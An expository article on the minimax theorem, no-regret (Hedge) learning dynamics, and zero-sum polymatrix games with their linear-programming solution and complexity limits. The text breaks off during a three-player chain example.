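# The minimax theorem in polymatrix and stochastic games, and Shapley's theorem

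## Matrix games, the minimax theorem and regret

The oldest general theorem in game theory is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on parlour games. It concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. The theorem states that every such game with finitely many options has a value, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can keep the first from exceeding. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that two-player zero-sum games are one of the few areas of social science with "a fairly sharp, unique prediction".

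Many conflicts involve more than two parties or more than one encounter. In a polymatrix game, many players are connected in a network, and each plays a two-player game with every neighbour. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the players meet repeatedly while the situation changes, partly because of their actions. Only some of the two-player theory holds for each class. Which parts hold matters most to players who have to learn the game by playing it.

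### The value of a matrix game

A matrix game is defined by a table of numbers with m rows and n columns. The row player picks a row i, the column player simultaneously picks a column j, and the column player pays the row player the entry aᵢⱼ. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins a penny if the faces match and loses one if they don't.

| | Heads | Tails |
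|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |

Any definite choice here loses to an opponent who predicts it, so players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the row player's expected payoff is A(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ aᵢⱼ.

A player's security level is the largest expected payoff they can guarantee whatever the others do. For the row player it is the maximum over x of the minimum over y of A(x, y). In matching pennies a row player restricted to definite choices can guarantee only −1, but a fair coin toss guarantees 0, since each column then yields ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1). The column player can do the reverse calculation and look for the y that minimises the row player's best reply. It is easy to see that

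max over x of min over y of A(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of A(x, y),

because on the right the row player replies with knowledge of y, and knowing more never hurts. Without mixing, the two sides in matching pennies are −1 and 1. The minimax theorem is the statement that with mixing they are always equal, and the common number is the value v. So a player loses nothing, on average, by announcing an optimal mixed strategy in advance.

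A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game the equilibria are exactly the pairs (x, y) in which x guarantees the row player at least v and y holds the row player to at most v. Such a pair yields exactly v, and neither player can improve on that by deviating, so it is an equilibrium. Orabona (2019) proves the converse in *Online Learning*. At an equilibrium (x, y), the payoff A(x, y) equals the least that x can yield, which is at most the left side of the inequality above. It also equals the most that the row player can get against y, which is at least the right side. Since the left side is at most the right side, all these quantities are equal.

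The equilibrium gap measures how far a pair is from this. It is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, and in a zero-sum game the current payoff cancels out of that sum:

gap(x, y) = maxᵢ A(i, y) − minⱼ A(x, j),

where i and j stand for single rows and columns. If the row player shows heads 60 percent of the time in matching pennies and the column player tosses a fair coin, the row player has nothing to gain, the column player could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, and the gap is 0.2.

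### Computing the value

Against a known x the column player's best reply is always some single column, so the guarantee that x provides is the smallest of n numbers. Finding the best x is then a linear program, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

maximise u subject to Σᵢ xᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ u for every column j, with xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

Suppose that in matching pennies the row player shows heads with probability p. The two constraints are u ≤ 2p − 1 and u ≤ 1 − 2p, and the best choice is p = ½, with u = 0. The linear program is more useful when the answer isn't obvious from symmetry. If a match on heads pays 2 pennies instead of 1, the constraints become u ≤ 3p − 1 and u ≤ 1 − 2p. They cross at p = 2/5, with value 1/5. The row player now shows heads less often, even though heads pays more, because the column player has more reason to avoid heads.

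The column player's problem is the dual of this linear program. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) derives the minimax theorem from the fact that a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value if both have feasible solutions, as these two always do. In October 1947 George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem turned out to need an extra assumption, and von Stengel gives a corrected proof.

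### Regret and the Hedge update

The linear program needs the whole table. A player who doesn't know the table, or faces one too large to write down, can still learn from repeated play. In each round t the players choose mixed strategies xₜ and yₜ, and afterwards each of them observes what every one of their own actions would have earned. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over T rounds the row player's regret is

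R₁ = maxᵢ Σₜ A(i, yₜ) − Σₜ A(xₜ, yₜ),

and the column player's, who wants the payments small, is

R₂ = Σₜ A(xₜ, yₜ) − minⱼ Σₜ A(xₜ, j).

A learner is no-regret if its regret divided by T tends to zero whatever the other players do. No deterministic rule guarantees this, including the rule of playing whichever action has done best so far. In matching pennies, an opponent who can predict the learner's actions wins every round, so the learner's total payoff is −T. One of the two fixed actions would have earned at least 0 against the same sequence of opponent actions, so the regret is at least T.

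Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, avoids the trap by shifting probability gradually. It starts from the uniform distribution and updates

xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) · exp(η A(i, yₜ)) / Zₜ,

where η > 0 is a step size and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to one. The column player uses the same rule with the sign of the payoff reversed.

The regret bound has a short proof, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) takes essentially this route. Give each action the weight exp(η × its total payoff so far), so that Hedge plays actions in proportion to their weights. The weights sum to m at the start, and at the end they sum to at least the weight of the best action. In each round the sum grows by the learner's average of exp(η × payoff), which for payoffs between −1 and 1 is at most exp(η × expected payoff + η²/2). Taking logarithms and comparing the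 start with the end gives

regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/2.

A small step size η makes the learner slow to find the good action, and a large one makes it overreact. The best compromise is η = √(2 ln m / T), which keeps the regret to at most √(2T ln m). Orabona stresses that this bound depends only weakly on the number of actions m. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order of growth against a worst-case opponent.

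For matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.012 and the regret is at most 118 pennies, or 0.012 per round. Some fixed row earns at least v against the opponent's average strategy, so a learner's average payoff is at least v − R₁/T, even against an opponent who knows how the learner works. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, note that a learner can also earn more than the value. If the opponent shows heads 60 percent of the time, the learner in this example earns at least 0.188 per round, while the equilibrium strategy would earn 0.

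### From regret to equilibrium

Now let both players learn. Average play is the pair (x̄, ȳ), where x̄ is the time-average of the strategies x₁, …, x_T and ȳ that of y₁, …, y_T. Let c be the row player's average payoff, c = (1/T) Σₜ A(xₜ, yₜ). Since A is linear in each player's strategy, a fixed row i would have earned A(i, ȳ) per round, and a fixed column j would have cost A(x̄, j). The two definitions of regret, divided by T, become

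R₁/T = maxᵢ A(i, ȳ) − c,

R₂/T = c − minⱼ A(x̄, j).

Adding them removes c:

(R₁ + R₂)/T = maxᵢ A(i, ȳ) − minⱼ A(x̄, j) = gap(x̄, ȳ).

The equilibrium gap of average play therefore equals the players' summed regret divided by T. For general payoff functions that are convex in one argument and concave in the other, Orabona proves that the gap is at most this quantity.

With two Hedge learners, the gap after T rounds is at most (√(2 ln m) + √(2 ln n))/√T. In matching pennies, the bound is 0.024 after 10,000 rounds, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 55,000 rounds. With 1,000 actions per player, the same guarantee takes about 550,000 rounds, ten times as many for 500 times the actions. The number of rounds grows much faster with accuracy, since halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many.

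The minimax theorem follows from this argument, which didn't assume it. The row player's security level is at least minⱼ A(x̄, j), because x̄ guarantees that amount. Likewise, ȳ holds the row player to at most maxᵢ A(i, ȳ). The difference between the two sides of the minimax inequality therefore lies between zero and (R₁ + R₂)/T. This difference doesn't depend on T, and the bound shrinks to zero as T grows, so the difference is zero. Freund and Schapire gave a version of this proof in which one player runs Hedge and the other plays a best response in every round. A player who always plays a best response has no positive regret, so only the learner's regret remains in the bound. Their journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), presents the argument as a new and simple proof of von Neumann's theorem. The proof is also constructive, because running the algorithm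 produces strategies that nearly attain the game's value.

### What makes two-player zero-sum games special

Learning in games with other payoffs leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution z over the players' actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a strategy of their own. One can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions from z and tells each player their part. Before the draw, any player may opt out and fix an action t, while the others still follow the mediator. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if opting out never pays:

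E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ E[uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action t of theirs,

where s is the drawn combination, s₋ᵢ is the part of it that belongs to the others, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The link with regret is direct. Pick one of T past rounds at random and let the players act as they did in that round. A player's greatest gain from opting out is their regret divided by T. No-regret learners therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every finite game, whatever its payoffs.

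In rock-paper-scissors, a mediator who makes the players tie every time, on each of the three actions equally often, produces a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player told to play rock would gain by switching to paper, but the definition only lets players opt out before they hear their action, and that earns 0 on average, the same as a tie. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' actions are correlated. But each player's marginal distribution puts probability one third on every action, and these marginals form a Nash equilibrium. The marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium always form a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, which is the fifth item in the following list. Cai and colleagues prove this for a larger class of games, and also name the first three items as properties worth testing there.

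1. Unique value: every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff.
2. Max-min strategies: every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player their security level.
3. Exchangeability: if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y).
4. Computation: a linear program finds an equilibrium.
5. Equilibrium collapse: the marginals of any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.
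6. Convergence of no-regret play: the equilibrium gap of average play tends to zero.

The equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal on its own. It follows that the value is unique, that equilibrium strategies are max-min strategies, and that equilibria are exchangeable. A player can therefore pick any optimal strategy without knowing which one the opponent has picked.

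These properties can all fail in a small two-player game that is not zero-sum. Suppose two friends want to meet at either the cinema or a concert. If both choose the cinema, the first gets 2 and the second 1. If both choose the concert, the first gets 1 and the second 2. If they miss each other, both get 0. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, but the two equilibria have different payoffs, and if each friend plays a strategy from a different one, they miss each other. The first friend's max-min strategy is to choose the cinema with probability 1/3, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. This strategy is not part of any equilibrium, since the first friend chooses the cinema with probability 1, 0 or 2/3 in the game's three equilibria. If the friends alternate together between the two places, each averages 1.5 per evening, while no fixed choice would have given either of them more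 than 1, so neither has any regret. But each friend's average play is an even mixture, and the first friend's best response to an even mixture is to always choose the cinema, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium. So equilibrium collapse and the convergence of no-regret play fail too.

Equilibria are also harder to compute in general games. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, and computer scientists call problems at least as hard as this one PPAD-hard. Requiring payoffs to sum to zero doesn't help once there are three players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. As Cai and colleagues note, the new game is exactly as hard to solve as the original. Any extension of the minimax theorem to more players therefore needs some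 further structure.

### Average play and the last iterate

The convergence result concerns average play. The last iterate, which is the strategy a player is using now, can behave quite differently, as in matching pennies.

If a and b are the row and column players' log-odds of playing heads, the equilibrium is a = b = 0. Near that point, one round of Hedge changes (a, b) to approximately (a + ηb, b − ηa). This step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to (a, b), and its length is η times the current distance from the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras the distance grows by a factor of about √(1 + η²) every round. Play therefore spirals outwards. It circles the equilibrium because the row player shifts towards matching the column player's recent choices, while the column player shifts away from matching the row player's.

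With η = 0.1 one turn takes about 63 rounds and the distance doubles every 139. If the row player starts at 51 percent heads and the column player at 50, then after some 420 rounds both are swinging between roughly 42 and 58 percent. (From an exactly uniform start Hedge would sit still, but only because the uniform distribution happens to be the equilibrium of this game.)

The last iterate and average play differ more when the step size is tuned to 10,000 rounds. Over the whole run, the distance from equilibrium doubles, so the last iterate has an equilibrium gap of at least 0.04, up from 0.02 at the start. Average play has a gap below 0.001 because the swings, which never die down, cancel in the average.

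Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, studies zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. In any such game, a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the players' probabilities never falls from one round to the next, and it rises whenever some player's actions earn unequal payoffs. Unless play starts at an equilibrium, the sum grows without limit and play spirals towards the boundary. Eventually, in every round, at least one action has probability below any given positive threshold. In the continuous-time version the sum stays constant and play circles, so the outward drift comes entirely from taking discrete steps. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, find the same movement towards the boundary when players use different step sizes, and even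 decreasing ones.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) follows a small square of starting points around the equilibrium of matching pennies, with step size 0.1. Over 3,000 rounds, the square spreads and twists into a shape like a tornado. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that, under a randomised form of the update, actual play concentrates around deterministic choices. Orabona gives an example in which both players use gradient descent instead of Hedge, and their average strategies converge to the equilibrium but the strategies themselves never do.

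A constant step size also weakens the guarantee for average play. The Hedge bound divided by T is (ln m)/(ηT) + η/2, and only the first term vanishes as T grows. At η = 0.1, the bound stays above 0.05 per player. For it to approach zero, the step size must be chosen based on the horizon or decrease over time.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the learning. Someone who wants to solve a game can store the averages and discard the rest. But the theorem does not protect a player who must act on their current strategy against an opponent who can read it. At 58 percent heads, that player can lose 0.16 pennies a round in a game whose value is 0. Some modified updates do better because their average converges faster, and others because their last iterate converges. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) analyses an update of the first kind. *Improved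 Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves last-iterate convergence for one of the second.

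## Zero-sum polymatrix games and the linear program that solves them

Requiring the payoffs to sum to zero helps very little when a game has more than two players, because adding a passive third player whose payoff offsets the other two makes any two-player game zero-sum but no easier to solve. For the two friends choosing between the cinema and a concert, the third player would be a bystander who loses 3 whenever they meet. For this reason, Cai and Daskalakis (2011), in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, rule out extending the theory to games with three-way interactions.

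The balancing player can be an active participant in the game. Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do doesn't change that player's incentives. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent. In one of their examples, three firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. Any two of the firms hurt each other by equal amounts, and their combined loss can be added to the third firm's payoff without changing its incentives. The game is strategically equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to a game in which all three firms receive the same payoff.

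In both examples the balancing player's payoff depends on a combination of two other players' actions. The bystander's loss from the first friend going to the cinema is 3 or 0, depending on where the second friend goes. Polymatrix games exclude such payoffs.

### Polymatrix games

A polymatrix game is a game on a graph. Each node is a player, and each edge is a two-player game between the players at its ends. A player chooses one strategy, uses it on all their edges, and sums the payoffs. If uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) is what player i receives on the edge with player j, the total payoff is

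uᵢ(s) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where the sum runs over i's neighbours. This format is compact. Ten players with three actions each, all playing each other, need 810 numbers, while a full payoff table for ten such players has 590,490.

Each player must use the same strategy in all of their games, so a polymatrix game is more than a collection of separate matrix games. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, start from a star-shaped network whose edges are all zero-sum, where von Neumann's approach still works. The central player can assume that each neighbour will try to minimize the central player's payoff, since the neighbours play no other games, and a linear program finds the strategy with the largest sum of guaranteed payoffs. In a triangle, the neighbours also play each other, so they may do better overall with strategies that don't minimize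 the first player's payoff.

A polymatrix game is zero-sum if Σᵢ uᵢ(s) = 0 for every combination s of actions. One way to ensure this is to make every edge a zero-sum game, but the whole game can be zero-sum even when some edges are not. Cai and colleagues describe a security game between evaders, who each choose an exit, and inspectors, who each watch one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for every evader they catch, and an evader who gets away wins 1. Suppose there is one evader, inspector A covers exits 1 and 2, and inspector B covers exits 3 and 4. The winnings always total 1, so subtracting 1 from any one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. But the payoffs on the edge between the evader and A total 1 if the evader heads for exit 1 or 2, and 0 if the evader heads for exit 3 or 4. Cai and Daskalakis give a similar example with gold miners, whose wagons cross mountain passes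 controlled by different gangs of thieves. The miners and thieves always divide the same amount of gold, but the amount at stake between one miner and one gang depends on the miner's route.

### The linear program

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a mixed strategy for each player, and let uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) be player i's expected payoff from action s when the others follow x. Cai and colleagues solve the game with this program:

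minimise w₁ + … + wₙ subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action s of theirs,

where each xᵢ must be a probability distribution. For a given x, the smallest permitted wᵢ is player i's best-response payoff. The players' actual payoffs sum to zero, so the sum of their best-response payoffs is the equilibrium gap, and the program minimises it.

The theorem states that the minimum is zero and that the strategies attaining it are exactly the Nash equilibria. Cai and colleagues first prove it using Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

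No feasible solution can be below zero. A best response does at least as well as the current strategy, so

Σᵢ wᵢ ≥ Σᵢ maxₛ uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(x) = 0.

Some feasible solution has objective value zero. By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium x\*. Let each wᵢ be player i's best-response payoff against x\*. At an equilibrium this equals the player's actual payoff, so the wᵢ sum to zero because the game is zero-sum. The minimum is therefore zero, and every equilibrium attains it.

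Conversely, suppose (x, w) attains zero. Then both inequalities above are equalities. Each player's best-response payoff is at least their actual payoff, and the two have the same sum over all players, so they are equal for every player. No player can gain by deviating, so x is an equilibrium.

This proof never mentions the graph. It works for any zero-sum game with any number of players, including the two friends and their bystander. There, however, the bystander's constraint is

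w₃ ≥ −3(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)),

where a and b are the friends' probabilities of choosing the cinema, and the product ab means that the program is no longer linear. In a polymatrix game, uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) is a sum of terms that each involve only one neighbour's probabilities, so every constraint is linear. Polynomial-time methods for linear programs then apply, and the program is small. For 100 players with 10 actions each, it has 1,100 variables and 1,000 payoff constraints, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of actions.

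The theorem also extends to approximate solutions. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves that if a solution is within ε of the minimum, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Conversely, if no player can gain more than ε, the strategies are within nε of the minimum.

### A three-player example

The following triangle is a numerical version of one that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou describe. Each of three players shows heads or tails.

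- Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies for 2 pennies. Player 1 wins if the faces match.
- Players 1 and 3 play matching pennies for 1 penny. Player 1 again wins if the faces match.
- Player 3 pays player 2 a bonus of 2 pennies whenever player 2 shows heads.

Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the probabilities of heads. The expected payoffs from each action are

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4h₂ + 2h₃ − 3 | 3 − 4h₂ − 2h₃ |
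| Player 2 | 4 − 4h₁ | 4h₁ − 2 |
| Player 3 | 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂ | 2h₁ − 1 − 2h₂ |

and the program minimises w₁ + w₂ + w₃, where each wᵢ is at least as large as both entries in player i's row. If all three toss fair coins, the smallest permitted values are 0, 2 and −1. Their sum of 1 is the equilibrium gap, and it is all due to player 2, who averages 1 but could earn 2 by always showing heads.

This program is simple enough to solve by hand. With each wᵢ as small as possible, the objective is

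[max(4 − 4h₁, 4h₁ − 2) + |2h₁ − 1|] + [|4h₂ + 2h₃ − 3| − 2h₂].

The first bracket contains only h₁. It falls until h₁ = 3/4 and rises afterwards, so its minimum is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. In the second bracket, for any h₃, the best choice of h₂ makes 4h₂ + 2h₃ equal to 3. The bracket then equals h₃ − 3/2, which is smallest at h₃ = 0, where h₂ = 3/4. The two minima are 3/2 and −3/2, so the minimum of the objective is zero, as it must be by the theorem.

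In the only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 show heads three quarters of the time and player 3 always shows tails. Their payoffs are 0, 1 and −1.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou consider what happens when the stakes between players 2 and 3 are much higher. If the bonus is 10 pennies instead of 2, player 2 always shows heads, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 exploits this by always showing heads too, and player 3 replies with tails. Player 1 now wins 2 pennies from player 2 and loses 1 to player 3, making a profit of 1 from two games of matching pennies that would each be worth 0 on their own.

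### A proof by duality alone

Nash's theorem rests on a fixed-point argument, a much more advanced tool than linear programming. Cai and colleagues thought it would be surprising if a fact about a linear program depended on Nash's theorem, and their second proof uses duality instead.

Put the actions of all the players into one long list, and let R be the square matrix whose rows and columns both follow that list. The entry in the row for player i's action s and the column for player j's action r is uᵢⱼ(s, r) if the two are neighbours, and zero otherwise. A profile of mixed strategies x becomes a long vector made of n blocks, each summing to one. The entry of Rx for player i's action s is then uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ), and for any two profiles x and y,

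yᵀRx = Σᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

This is the sum of the payoffs each player would get by switching alone from x to y. The zero-sum condition becomes xᵀRx = 0 for every profile x.

For a given x, the players' best-response payoffs add up to the maximum of yᵀRx over all profiles y. The linear program therefore computes

min over x of max over y of yᵀRx,

and its dual computes

max over y of min over x of yᵀRx.

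The first expression is at least zero, because for any x, choosing y = x gives xᵀRx = 0. The second is at most zero, because for any y, choosing x = y also gives zero. Both programs have feasible solutions, so by duality the two expressions are equal, and both are zero. Hence there is a profile x against which no y yields a positive total, and by the last step of the first proof, this profile is an equilibrium. Linear programming therefore proves that an equilibrium exists and gives a way to find one.

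The three-player example shows what a dual solution does. Weight player 1's constraints for heads and tails by 3/4 and 1/4, do the same for player 2, and give player 3's constraints weights of 0 and 1. Adding everything up yields

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ h₃,

so the objective cannot be negative, and it can be zero only if player 3 never shows heads. The weights are the equilibrium strategies themselves. Cai and colleagues show that an optimal dual solution is always an equilibrium too. The dual makes each player choose actions that minimise what their neighbours earn from playing them. Edges elsewhere in the network don't depend on the player's choice, and all payoffs sum to zero, so giving the neighbours as little as possible is the same as earning as much as possible.

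There is a symmetry behind this. Applying the zero-sum condition to the profile halfway between x and y gives

yᵀRx + xᵀRy = 0,

an identity that *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) derives for the same class of payoffs. Exchanging the two profiles therefore reverses the sign. We can think of two people who each choose a complete profile, with one paying the other yᵀRx. Their game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game in which both are in the same position, so its value has to be zero.

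### Moving payoffs between edges

Cai and Daskalakis showed that any zero-sum polymatrix game, meaning one in which all players' payoffs sum to zero in total, can be rewritten with constant-sum edges and the same payoffs. Such a game therefore differs from one in which every edge is zero-sum mostly in how the payoffs are divided among the edges.

Let tᵢⱼ(r, s) = uᵢⱼ(r, s) + uⱼᵢ(s, r) be the total payoff on the edge between i and j, and write 1 for each player's first action. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, every edge satisfies

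tᵢⱼ(1, 1) + tᵢⱼ(r, s) = tᵢⱼ(1, s) + tᵢⱼ(r, 1).

To see why, we fix everyone else's actions and let i and j run through the four combinations, with all payoffs summing to zero in each one. Every other edge involves at most one of the two players, so it contributes equally to both sides and cancels, leaving only the edge between i and j.

The two friends' game fails this condition, since meeting yields a total of 3 at either place and missing each other yields 0, and 3 + 3 is not 0 + 0. Adding bystanders therefore cannot turn it into a zero-sum polymatrix game. Some games that look far from zero-sum do satisfy the condition, such as an example resembling the prisoner's dilemma in Lahiri's *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (2025). Both players get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1/4 and the other gets 3/2. The condition holds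 because 3/2 + 1 = 5/4 + 5/4. Lahiri shows that a linear program finds the equilibria of every two-player game in which the sum of payoffs splits into a part for each player's action. This also follows from the polymatrix theorem, because a bystander can give each player their part on a separate edge.

The new payoffs are

ûᵢⱼ(r, s) = uᵢⱼ(r, s) + tᵢⱼ(1, 1) − tᵢⱼ(r, 1).

So player i receives a correction on each edge that depends only on i's own action r. If we add the new payoffs of i and j and apply the condition above, the total on the edge is always tᵢⱼ(1, 1). The transformation also leaves each player's overall payoff unchanged, because i's corrections, summed over all of i's edges, equal the change in everyone's total payoff when i moves from r to 1 while all the others play 1. In a zero-sum game that change is zero.

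In the game with one evader and two inspectors, suppose we change the evader's payoffs for exits 3 and 4 by adding 1 on the edge with A and subtracting 1 on the edge with B, and leave all other payoffs the same. The payoffs on the edge with A then always sum to 1, and those on the edge with B always sum to 0. It is as if the evader started with 1 penny and gave it to whichever inspector made the catch.

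The edges generally have to be constant-sum, not zero-sum, to keep every payoff the same. But subtracting a constant from a player's payoff doesn't change the player's incentives, so we can assume that every edge is zero-sum when finding equilibria.

### Recognising a zero-sum polymatrix game

The definition requires the players' payoffs to sum to zero for every combination of actions. Checking each combination is infeasible in a large network, since 30 players with two actions each have more than a billion combinations. Cai and colleagues give a polynomial-time test that uses the fact that the total is constant exactly when no single player can ever change it by switching actions.

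For each player i and each pair of actions r and s, the test finds the greatest increase in the total that i could cause by switching from s to r, over everything the others might do. All edges that don't involve i cancel. What remains is a sum with one term per neighbour,

Σⱼ [tᵢⱼ(r, sⱼ) − tᵢⱼ(s, sⱼ)],

and each neighbour's action can be chosen separately to make its own term as large as possible. The game is constant-sum if and only if this maximum is zero for every player and every pair of actions. With 30 players and two actions there are only 60 such maxima to compute. Evaluating the total at any one combination then shows whether the constant is zero.

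The edge condition from the previous subsection is not enough by itself. Cai and colleagues give a two-player game with payoffs (0, 0) and (−3, 0) in the top row and (1, 2) and (0, 0) in the bottom row. The players' payoffs sum to 0, −3, 3 and 0, so the game passes the edge condition. It fails the full test because the sum rises by 3 when the row player switches from top to bottom.

### History of the theorem

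Polymatrix games were studied long before this linear program was found. Elena Janovskaja's *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* appeared in 1968. L. M. Bregman and I. N. Fokin covered the zero-sum case in a Russian article in 1987 and in *On Separable Non-Cooperative Zero-Sum Games* in 1998. They required the payoffs to sum to zero over all players, but not on each edge. They also used linear programming, but the number of variables and constraints in their programs grew exponentially. In special cases they handled this with column generation, a form of the simplex method that adds variables only when they are needed. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who found this work only after proving their own results, believed that it could be developed into a polynomial-time algorithm but was not yet one.

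For networks in which every edge is zero-sum, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou replaced the n players with two representatives. Each representative names one of the original players and an action for that player, and the two receive whatever the named players would earn from each other. A representative would prefer to name the most profitable players and neglect the rest, so the representatives also play a very high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors with one option for each original player. The only equilibrium of that game is to choose all options equally often. Solving the combined game gives an approximate equilibrium of the network, and a further linear program makes it exact.

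Ilan Adler pointed out in April 2009 that the side game was unnecessary, since a linear program can require the representatives to name all the players equally often. Cai and Daskalakis then proved that the same program works when only the players' total payoff is zero. In that setting the two-representative game, which they called the lawyer game, is not zero-sum in general, but it is when both lawyers give their clients equal weight. Ozan Candogan noticed that the program could be rewritten in terms of the original players' payoffs, which yields the short version above. The 2016 article by Cai, Candogan and colleagues starts from that version and adds the proof by duality.

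### Attempts to widen the class

The result does not extend to networks whose edges are strictly competitive games, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's conference abstract had said that it did. In a strictly competitive game, any change of strategies that benefits one player harms the other. With two players, such a game is a zero-sum game with each player's payoffs measured in different units. But in a network, a player adds up payoffs from several edges, so the units matter. Suppose two edges join the same pair of players. On one, the row player gets 2A and the column player −A, and on the other, the row player gets −A and the column player 2A. Each edge is strictly competitive, but together they give both players A, so the players have identical interests. Cai and Daskalakis used this idea to show that finding an equilibrium with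 strictly competitive edges is PPAD-hard. They avoided the double edges by splitting each player into two copies and adding a third player whose games force the copies to use the same strategy.

Allowing some edges on which the two players receive identical payoffs has the same effect. Any two-player game with payoff tables C and D is the sum of a game in which both players receive (C + D)/2 and a zero-sum game in which the first receives (C − D)/2. A network that mixes the two kinds of edge can therefore simulate any polymatrix game. According to *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025), finding even an approximate equilibrium of such a game, to within some fixed constant, is PPAD-hard, and remains so when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

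Cai and Daskalakis hoped that the problem would be easier if the players were split into groups, with identical interests inside each group and zero-sum games between groups. But they proved that it is PPAD-hard with three groups. The case of two groups stayed open until June 2026, when *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is also PPAD-hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) proves this even for two groups of two players each.

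These team games do not contradict the polymatrix theorem, even though each team wins what the other loses. The total is zero only if every player receives the whole team's payoff, including payoffs from edges they are not on. A polymatrix player receives only the payoffs from their own edges, and the total is then no longer zero unless teammates have no games with each other, in which case the linear program applies.

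The more successful extensions keep the zero-sum pairwise payoffs and change what the players can do. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) lets each player choose any number between −1 and 1, and computes equilibria of randomly generated five-player networks whose payoffs are polynomials of degree up to four. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves that a learning process converges to equilibrium in continuous games with any number of players, without assuming that payoffs are convex or concave. Other researchers have added states that change during play, combining polymatrix games with Shapley's stochastic games. Nobody has found a substantially broader class of payoffs for which the linear program still works, and Cai and colleagues listed finding one among their open problems. They also asked which games are strategically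 equivalent to a zero-sum polymatrix game, since solving the equivalent game would solve the original.

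## Which properties of two-player zero-sum games survive in polymatrix games

In zero-sum polymatrix games, a linear program still finds a Nash equilibrium, and equilibria still collapse, meaning that the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. But Cai and colleagues used two small networks of matching pennies games to show that a player's equilibrium payoff need not be unique, equilibrium strategies need not be max-min strategies, and equilibria need not be exchangeable.

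### A chain of three players

Players A, B and C stand in a line. B plays matching pennies with A and with C, for 1 penny each, and must show both the same side of the coin. A wins against B if their coins match, and B wins against C if theirs match. A can only show heads.

Let q and r be the probabilities that B and C show heads. The expected payoffs are

- A: 2q − 1
- B: −2(2q − 1)(1 − r)
- C: −(2q − 1)(2r − 1)

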